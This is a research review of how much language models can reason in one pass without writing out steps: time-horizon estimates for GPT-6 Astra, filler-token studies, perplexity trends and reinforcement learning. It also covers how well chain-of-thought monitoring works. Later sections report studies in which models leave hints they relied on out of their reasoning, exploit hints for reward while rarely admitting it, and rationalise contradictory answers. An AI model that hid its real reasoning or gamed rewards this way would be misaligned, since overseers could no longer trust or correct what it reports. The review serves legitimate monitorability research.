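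The uneven results also show that the amount of serial work in a minute of human time varies from task to task. Astra's horizon was 15 seconds on KenKen and 1.5 minutes on sudoku. Its longest usable horizon, 2.6 hours, was for spotting sabotage in a record of another AI agent's actions. Astra did no better than GPT-5.5 on that task, detecting 54% of the sabotage to GPT-5.5's 56% when the researchers allowed a false alarm rate of 1.5%. A person probably needs hours for such a task because the record is long and people read one line at a time. A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a long reading task doesn't necessarily require a long chain of steps.

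A time horizon measures how much human work a single pass can replace, but it is a much weaker measure of how many dependent steps the pass contains. A half-hour horizon is compatible with the view that depth is the limit if a network can do most of that work in parallel.

### A second measurement, on mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models before their release, measured Astra separately, using only problems from mathematics competitions. The result, which OpenAI published in Astra's system card, was a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because some of the problems or their solutions might have been in Astra's training data.

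Think Fast reports similar results on competition mathematics. Its best fit for Astra was 15 minutes, and the median from resampling was 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. The agreement between the two groups makes an error in one group's procedure a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out contamination, because both groups may have used problems that Astra had seen.

In AISI's broader study of December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that several of the properties they track were changing faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), puts Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes of work for a student who is strong at competitions. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. Astra's horizon is therefore nearly seven times the earlier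 models' best by the December figures, and almost nine times GPT-5.6 Sol's by the September ones.

The mathematics measurements also suggest that the jump was sudden. Greenblatt's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 is almost identical to AISI's for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two used different methods, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

### Beside METR's time horizons

Models that can write out their reasoning and use tools have much longer horizons. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. That is about 40 to 108 times Astra's 15 to 40 minutes, but this ratio doesn't show how much written reasoning multiplies what a model can do.

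The ratio includes the benefit of tools and feedback as well as written reasoning, because the two sets of tasks are so different. METR uses mostly software tasks, in which a model can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again over many rounds. Most of the no-CoT questions have one-word or numerical answers, and many come from exams and puzzles.

The human baselines also differ. METR compares models with skilled workers doing tasks in their own field, while Think Fast uses the average time a person with a calculator would take, which a model estimated for many of the questions. A question that takes an average person ten minutes might take a specialist one minute. No one knows what a no-CoT horizon on METR's tasks would be either, since a programming task that takes several hours has no single answer that a model could give immediately.

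Growth rates are somewhat easier to compare, because a constant difference between the scales does not affect them. Ward and colleagues compared their doubling time of 373 days with an earlier METR figure of 182 days for models that reason in writing. The two kinds of horizon grew at a similar pace until GPT-4 and then diverged. The team concluded that most gains since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single pass. This is some of the best evidence that written steps drive recent progress, although it is weaker because the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

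Astra does not fit that pattern. The data behind the forecast ended in April 2026, and the team tested Astra in early September. In those five months, the longest no-CoT horizon grew by a factor of between 5 and 13, if the central estimates are right. Horizons on METR's tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow by a factor of 2.6 in five months. Single-pass ability therefore seems to have grown faster than ability with written reasoning over this period. One new model is not enough to establish a trend, and GPT-5.5's wide interval overlaps with Astra's, but the large gains on individual benchmarks do not depend on either interval.

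### Whether memory explains the scores

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include factual questions and that the headline figure is an imperfect measure of reasoning. A model can answer factual questions from memory in one pass. They do not publish their datasets, to keep the questions out of training data, but other organisations had already published some of the underlying benchmarks.

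Better memory does not seem to be the main cause of Astra's gains, since it should have raised exam scores most. Those scores rose by only 8 or 9 points, compared with 64 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 56 on causal reasoning. This is partly because GPT-5.5 already did well on exams and had less room to improve. The share of GPT-5.5's errors that Astra eliminated, which corrects for this, was about 42% on multiple-choice A-level questions, 69% on GPQA Diamond, 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on n-hop lookup.

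Memorisation is a poor explanation for n-hop lookup, because there are far too many possible tables to memorise. It is a better explanation for competition mathematics, where old problems and their solutions are widely available online. AISI's caveat is therefore important, because its whole estimate comes from such problems. A test on problems written after Astra's training would show how much contamination matters.

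A model can also combine memory with computation. It might recognise the type of a competition problem, recall a formula and do a short calculation. A student without the formula might need half an hour to reach the same answer. Astra would then have a long horizon on the problem despite doing few serial steps, even if it had never seen the problem before.

### Whether the models were reasoning out of sight

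A model might also have written reasoning that the researchers did not see, since commercial models often generate reasoning tokens that users never receive. Astra has no public setting that turns reasoning off, so Think Fast used low reasoning effort and instructed the model to give its answer as the first token. The paper reports essentially perfect compliance, with no reasoning tokens, and again found none in a later round of about 71,000 answers.

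OpenAI, which can switch the reasoning off internally, found the same change. With reasoning disabled, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks require the model to answer immediately with a number, so it can't write out its working in tool calls or explanatory text. Hidden text is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

Tasks with longer outputs are weaker evidence of what a model can do without writing anything down, because the answer itself can contain intermediate steps. Including six such benchmarks raises Astra's best-fit horizon from 18.7 to 25.4 minutes. This problem does not affect the headline figure, which uses only short answers.

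Some of the measured gain may also come from better prompting. The team gave Astra a new system prompt that told it not to plan, verify or use scratch space, which helped draw out its no-CoT ability. GPT-5.5 had not received this prompt. The team also took one answer per question from Astra and eight from GPT-5.5. They think neither difference matters much, but they did not report retesting GPT-5.5 with the new prompt.

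These horizons are lower bounds. A reasoning model rarely has to answer immediately during training, so the test is unfamiliar to it. A better prompt might raise its score, as filler tokens do on some of the benchmarks.

### What makes single-pass ability grow

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) directly studied four things that developers can change: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of training data generated by other models. They examined how each affects a model's performance without a chain of thought (no-CoT performance) and its CoT controllability, which is how well it follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought.

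OpenAI found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve no-CoT reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The finding links reinforcement learning to controllability but not to better no-CoT reasoning. This matters for interpreting DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose gains could have come from a better network or from longer reasoning. OpenAI's result fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use its written steps well, but it does not establish this, because a method can improve both the network and the use of written steps.

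The two abilities are also hard to separate in practice. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that controllability increased during reinforcement learning and that the increase correlated with growth in no-CoT ability.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers measure how well it has learned by its perplexity on text it has not seen. If p₁, p₂, … p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

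log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

We should expect models with lower perplexity to be better at answering without written steps. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in one pass, and ordinary text often leaves out the steps behind a number or a name. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku does an unwritten addition to predict the year of a journal volume. A model that can do more of these calculations internally gives higher probabilities to the right tokens, which lowers its perplexity, so pretraining rewards doing them.

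The perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently been falling much faster. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from its own software, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

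These numbers look small because they are averages per token. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a year of progress at the old rate makes a 100-token passage about nine times as probable under the model, while a year at the new rate makes it about six million times as probable.

Astra's jump is consistent with when perplexity began to fall faster. The forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 used data that ended only two months after that change, so it was based on a slower rate of improvement than the one that followed.

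draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the no-CoT ability of the finished model. A base model is the network after pretraining and before any further training. The post concludes that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to better no-CoT performance, and it asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has.

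A correlation across successive models is weak evidence of a cause by itself. Newer models are usually larger, train on better data and have improved designs, so almost any two measures of quality will improve together. Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. A plausible mechanism and OpenAI's study strengthen the case for a causal link.

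Astra's gain may have come partly from lower perplexity and partly from its architecture. draganover treats architectural improvements as an additional boost, citing the reports that Astra is a looped model. Extra loops would add depth, whereas better pretraining could teach a network of the same depth to use its layers more effectively. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare a looped model with an ordinary one of the same perplexity.

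## Why writing out steps raises accuracy

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it makes more passes through its layers, has more positions to compute on, adds text about the topic to its own input, and gets more chances to catch a mistake. Any of these could raise accuracy.

The serial-depth explanation is that each written result re-enters the network at the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on it. The parallel explanation is that every extra token gives the layers another position to work at, so the content of the text matters little. The recall explanation is that the text helps the model recall facts and methods from training that it would not otherwise have used. The retry explanation is that a long text contains several attempts, and the model can abandon the ones that go wrong.

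All four may be partly true, but they predict different results when researchers change what the model writes.

| Explanation | Meaningless filler in place of the steps | Steps from a different problem | Many short chains in place of a long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | Fails on long chains of dependent steps | Fails | Fails if each chain is too short |
| Parallel computation | Works on tasks that split into independent parts | Works on the same tasks | Works if each chain has enough tokens |
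| Recall | Fails | Fails | Works if some chains bring out the right memory |
| Retrying | Fails | Fails | Works if something can pick out the right answer |

### Filler tokens in a small model

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, add positions but carry no result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether written steps help by adding parallel computation or by allowing serial computation. Like the padding tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's work, filler tokens cannot take a transformer outside the complexity class TC0.

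Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens such as dots. In their main task, 3SUM, the model sees a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three of them add up to zeros, adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

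Checking every triple takes a lot of computation but few dependent steps. One dot can hold the sum of 22 and 13, another the sum of 05 and 75, and so on for every pair. In the next layer, the model checks at each dot whether a third item completes the pair.

The researchers trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters on ten million examples. On lists of twelve items, it was always right with dots. Without them, it was right 66% of the time, close to guessing on this task, despite training for five times as long.

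The model learned to use the dots only from a particular kind of example. Half of its training data showed the sums of all the pairs written out in a fixed order. The dots gave no benefit when the researchers trained the model on dots alone, or in eight of nine runs where the written examples were serial, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. Human reasoning is often serial, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They cited earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it.

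### Filler tokens in large models

Later models do benefit from filler tokens or repeats of the problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems and required an immediate numerical answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a count from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots, dummy Latin text, and stating the problem five times worked about as well. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024.

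Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the 45-point gain from written reasoning. A longer count, to 3,000, still gave only 50%. Extra positions therefore account for a small part of the benefit for this model on these problems. The share might be larger in a model trained to use filler.

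On generated arithmetic problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did no better with filler. GPT-5.2 gained eight points when the prompt repeated the problem, but showed no clear gain from filler. Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points from repeats, but filler lowered its accuracy from 53% to 32%. Filler had helped the same model with chains of facts. Greenblatt notes that the overall results would also fit with filler helping only on arithmetic.

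GPT-6 Astra gained twice as much from filler as Claude Opus 4.5 did on competition mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that counting to 500 raised Astra's score of 77% by 12.4 points, removing more than half of its errors. The same count added about 4 points each on GPQA Diamond and a task called Hash. Astra already scored at least 99% on three of the other tasks, so filler could not help on those. On a strategic scheming task with numerical answers, counting to just 10 lowered its score by 14 points. Neither study sorted its tasks by how much of the work can run in parallel, so the uneven gains do not directly test the parallel explanation.

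### What models compute on the filler

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the internal vectors of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve a short system of equations, such as finding 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, which requires computing 102, 81, 243 and 164 in that order. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

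These gains are surprising under the parallel explanation, because each value depends on the one before it. To see where the model computed each value, the researchers translated the vectors at every layer and position directly into tokens, a technique called the logit lens. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, each in a higher layer than the last. With 25 dots of filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

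The filler computation therefore looked like an ordinary single pass with extra positions, not like a written derivation. A large model has enough layers for four dependent steps with or without the filler. The extra positions may make each step more reliable without lengthening the chain.

The researchers also checked that the model used what it had computed at the dots. They took two questions with the same arithmetic but different values of y, and copied the stored keys and values at the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 236th place among the model's candidates to about 15th, although the model gave that answer outright in only 6% of cases. Filler before the question did not help on these tasks, as the parallel explanation predicts, because a token cannot attend to text that comes after it.

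Another task asked for the sum of two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong despite the filler, both numbers were usually still readable in its vectors, but their sum was missing. The model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them, so better recall would not have fixed these errors. The recall explanation fits obscure facts better. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helped on questions about a single fact, which require almost no computation.

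### Reasoning about the wrong maze

If written steps help because of their content, steps about a different problem should not help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* explores cells in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Its trace lists every cell it considers, with both numbers.

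The researchers trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from correct routes alone. Another learned to write the A* trace for the maze and then the route. A third learned from shuffled traces, where each maze came with the A* trace for a different maze, followed by the correct route through the original. The researchers later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a larger pretrained model, using 50,000 mazes. The table gives the percentage of correct routes.

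| Training data | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, mazes with long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The small models did as well when trained on shuffled traces, which described other mazes, as when trained on correct ones. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on shuffled traces found 11.7% of routes, while the one trained on correct traces found none. After further reinforcement learning, the model trained on shuffled traces still wrote traces about other mazes, yet it reached 99.5% on familiar mazes, compared with 89.6% for the one trained on correct traces. Shuffling only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which suggests that consistency in the traces mattered more than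 relevance for these models.

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that researchers should treat reasoning tokens as carriers of a computation's state from one pass to the next, regardless of what they mean in English. A text could be useless to a reader and still help the model. Shuffled traces probably do not carry even this kind of state. They had no connection to the maze during training, so a model could do no better than write a trace without regard to the maze it was given.

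The benefit must then come from something other than the traces' content. The traces often ran to thousands of tokens, so they may have helped as filler, or learning to predict them may have taught the model how mazes are structured. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because every model that trained on traces also wrote one before answering.

The Qwen3-8B results are quite different. Compared with training on routes alone, shuffled traces gave no benefit, while correct traces added 21 points on mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues still describe these results as largely consistent with the rest, because shuffled traces raised accuracy far above the 1.3% that Qwen3-8B scored before this training, but training on routes alone did too. They suggest that Qwen3-8B may already have learned to solve mazes in pretraining, which would explain its high scores without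 traces. The result they found in small models trained from scratch therefore does not carry over to the one large pretrained model they tried.

The content of the steps also matters in models trained to reason. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped models partway through their reasoning and read off the answer they favoured. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a set of exam questions was 50% without reasoning, 60% after 512 tokens and 77% after 8,192. Inserting equally long reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points in both Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Random tokens lowered accuracy less, so the unrelated reasoning probably misled the models as well as failing to help them.

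### Why voting cannot replace depth

A developer with a fixed number of tokens for a question can have the model write one long chain of reasoning, or have it write several short ones and take the most common answer. The short chains give the model more attempts, but they don't increase the number of steps that can build on one another, because the model writes each chain without access to the others.

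In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a problem about networks. The input describes two separate networks, a starting point in one, and a possible destination in each. The model has to identify which destination can be reached from the starting point, so guessing is right half the time.

A single chain of polynomial length is provably enough to solve the problem. Assuming that some problems in L lie outside TC0, a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does no better than guessing as the networks grow. A transformer that writes a constant number of tokens stays inside TC0. A MAJORITY gate can count the votes, so voting adds only constant depth and the combined circuit is still too shallow to solve the problem.

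Suppose each network is a single path of 100 links with randomly numbered points, and each written step can look up the neighbours of only one point. A chain with at most 49 lookups is right exactly half the time, because its lookups don't reveal which path leads where, and so is a vote among a thousand such chains. Voting raises accuracy when each chain does better than chance. If every chain is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote among 101 chains is right about 98% of the time.

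The limit of one point per step is a simplifying assumption, and Mirtaheri and colleagues say it has no direct theoretical backing. A deep network can follow many links in one pass by combining them in pairs, so a real model may need fewer written steps than the example suggests.

The experiments used networks in which every junction offers a short way, a longer way and a dead end. One four-layer model, trained to write out shortest routes, could not compute far enough ahead to identify the short branch, so it had to guess at each junction. For a network with d sections, the chance of guessing right throughout is 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), which is 1 in 768 for five sections. The model found no valid routes in such networks when it wrote a single chain. At those odds, it would need more than 500 attempts for an even chance of producing one complete route, and it would also need a way to recognise that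 route.

Another model learned to write out a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and backtracks if the branch fails. It found a valid route every time with a single long chain. Extra depth and error correction both contribute, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The written search records which branches have failed, so the model can avoid them, while a fresh attempt starts without that record.

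Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did better than chance, partly because they first described their general approach. Below that length, taking more samples barely helped. Once the chains of reasoning were long enough, taking more samples raised accuracy with less compute than making the chains longer.

### When short chains compete

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested a model on ordinary benchmarks after filling its thinking section with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so it went straight to its solution. At equal token budgets, this did better than normal thinking with a forced cut-off. Sampling several such solutions in parallel was also competitive with long thinking.

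*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared several parallel chains with a single chain that the researchers kept extending by adding the word "Wait". With a budget of 16,000 tokens, the parallel chains were about 22% more accurate. Extending a single chain sometimes lowered accuracy.

These results show that extra length can be wasteful, not that written steps are unnecessary. A model that skips its thinking section still writes out a solution, usually with its working, and the parallel chains in the "Wait" experiment were complete chains of thought. That experiment supports the retry explanation for problems that a model can finish within each chain, such as many problems from mathematics benchmarks. In the network experiments, more samples also helped once each chain was long enough to finish. When a problem needs a longer chain than any of the samples contains, there may be no correct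 answer among them to vote for.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. If this training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, much of the gain from reasoning models comes from drawing out existing ability.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can solve at all.

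Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%. After training, the model solves the easier problem in 80% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Training made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, yet the base model can solve more of the test.

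To estimate pass@k without much noise, researchers take n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Over 450 steps of training, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on new mathematics problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

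Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model produced at least one valid chain for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

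Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. Distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one, instead raised the whole pass@k curve. They concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they studied mostly made existing ones more likely.

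### Replies and later evidence

A model can learn to solve new problems even if its pass@256 falls, because it may stop solving others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during reinforcement learning. It attributes the fall in pass@256 to too much training on problems that the model can already solve.

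That result needs a control, because the model would probably solve some of these problems in a second batch of attempts without any training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. In a further experiment that avoids this issue, training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

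*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that training makes new problems solvable by improving existing skills. Errors accumulate over a long chain, so improving each step makes a large difference. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes 20 steps about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would usually have failed to solve even with 256 attempts.

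Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar case in their network experiments. One model had learned to write direct paths, but it occasionally recovered from a wrong turn by backtracking, which had not appeared in its original training data. The researchers repeatedly trained it on its own successful chains. After four rounds, its chains were longer, and the share that gave a valid route had risen from 21% to 92% on networks with three sections. The repeated training turned backtracking from an occasional behaviour into a reliable one.

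*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model was likely to produce, but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. Both findings can be true, because training could build a few new features without changing how the model represents arithmetic errors.

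The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. It cites a proof that a common family of training methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, because there is nothing to reward. But whether the model ever produces one depends on the number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. For someone who can make only a few hundred attempts, raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in three is a new ability, even if the solution was always possible in principle.

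The base models in these pass@k tests also wrote out their reasoning, using up to 16,384 tokens per attempt in most tests. A high pass@256 for a base model therefore does not show that the model could have found the answers in a single pass. To measure what writing adds, researchers have to compare pass@k for the same model with and without written steps. Gekhman and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found a gain on factual questions.

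## Whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer

The maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues showed that a model can benefit from the text it writes even when that text does not describe how it found the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. But experiments on faithfulness measure several different properties, and a chain of thought can have one without the others.

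### Three properties of a trace

The written reasoning causes the answer if changing the reasoning would change the answer. It is complete if it mentions everything that influenced the answer, and informative if readers can learn what they want to know from it, such as whether the model cheated.

Suppose a question asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and the prompt happens to include an answer key that wrongly gives 418. The model answers 418. Here are three traces it might have written:

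| What the model writes | Does the text cause the answer? | Is it complete? | Does it reveal that the model used the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78, so the total is 418." | Yes | No | No |
| "The key gives 418, so I will answer 418." | No, the model would have given 418 without writing anything | Yes | Yes |
| "The prompt includes a key. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78, so the total is 418." | Yes | No | Probably |

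In the top row, the model wrote 78 instead of 68 because the key biased it towards 418. If someone corrected the 78 to 68, the model would answer 408. The written steps therefore produce the answer but omit the reason for the mistake.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the same point more generally. Even when a reader can work out the answer from a trace, the trace may have had no effect on the model's answer. A trace that did affect the answer may still omit something important from the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, requiring a faithful trace to be logically sound, causally relevant and complete. All three traces in the table fail it, although two would alert a reader to the key.

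### Influences that models leave out

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of completeness in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often chose that option on new questions and never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. When the pattern led the models to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed reasons for that answer.

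The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment by Turpin and colleagues as a test of the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The researchers compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, and the feature changed the answers without appearing in the reasoning. But the bias could still have worked through the reasoning by tilting it towards B, as the key tilted the multiplication. The experiment shows that the traces were incomplete, but not whether they caused the answers.

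Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one kind, the user suggested an answer. Another put the answer in data attached to the question, and a third put it in what looked like code for grading the test. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

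Chen and colleagues also studied training in which models learned to exploit hints for reward. The models used the hints increasingly often, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints least often, 35.5% of the time, when the hints encouraged them to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

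The rate also depends on which text the researchers read and how they score it. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies to the user. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In a separate analysis, Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models in such studies mean little.

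*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because a transformer spreads its computation across many parallel parts and nobody should expect a step-by-step narrative to contain all of it. This is a fair objection to treating the hint results as a general measure of faithfulness. It matters less to a reader who wants to know whether the model used a leaked answer key, since a trace that omits the key leaves that reader uninformed whatever the reason.

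### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, and models might behave differently without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one film came out later than another. The questions in each pair differed only in the order of the two things, so the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no.

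For example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. They also asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The same reasoning should have led to yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing in one of them that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

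Each argument looks reasonable on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's overall lean towards yes or no on that group of questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, about 13%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking.

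In Chen and colleagues' study, the same Claude model's written reasoning omitted 75% of the hints that changed its answers. The two figures are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many in which no bias was strong enough to matter. A model can give contradictory answers to very few ordinary questions and still omit most of the outside influences on its answers from its written reasoning.

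Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not established what causes the contradictions. Rewording a question might make the model recall different facts, and the written reasoning from those facts would then really produce the different answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because models sometimes kept the facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other. They could also partly predict the bias from a model's internal vectors before it had written any reasoning.

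### Cutting, spoiling and rewording the text

Researchers can test whether written reasoning causes an answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged only four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

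In one multiple-choice question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model had to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written steps, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The model therefore used its written steps, even though the correct figure was still in the question.

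The table gives results for six of the eight sets. The last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
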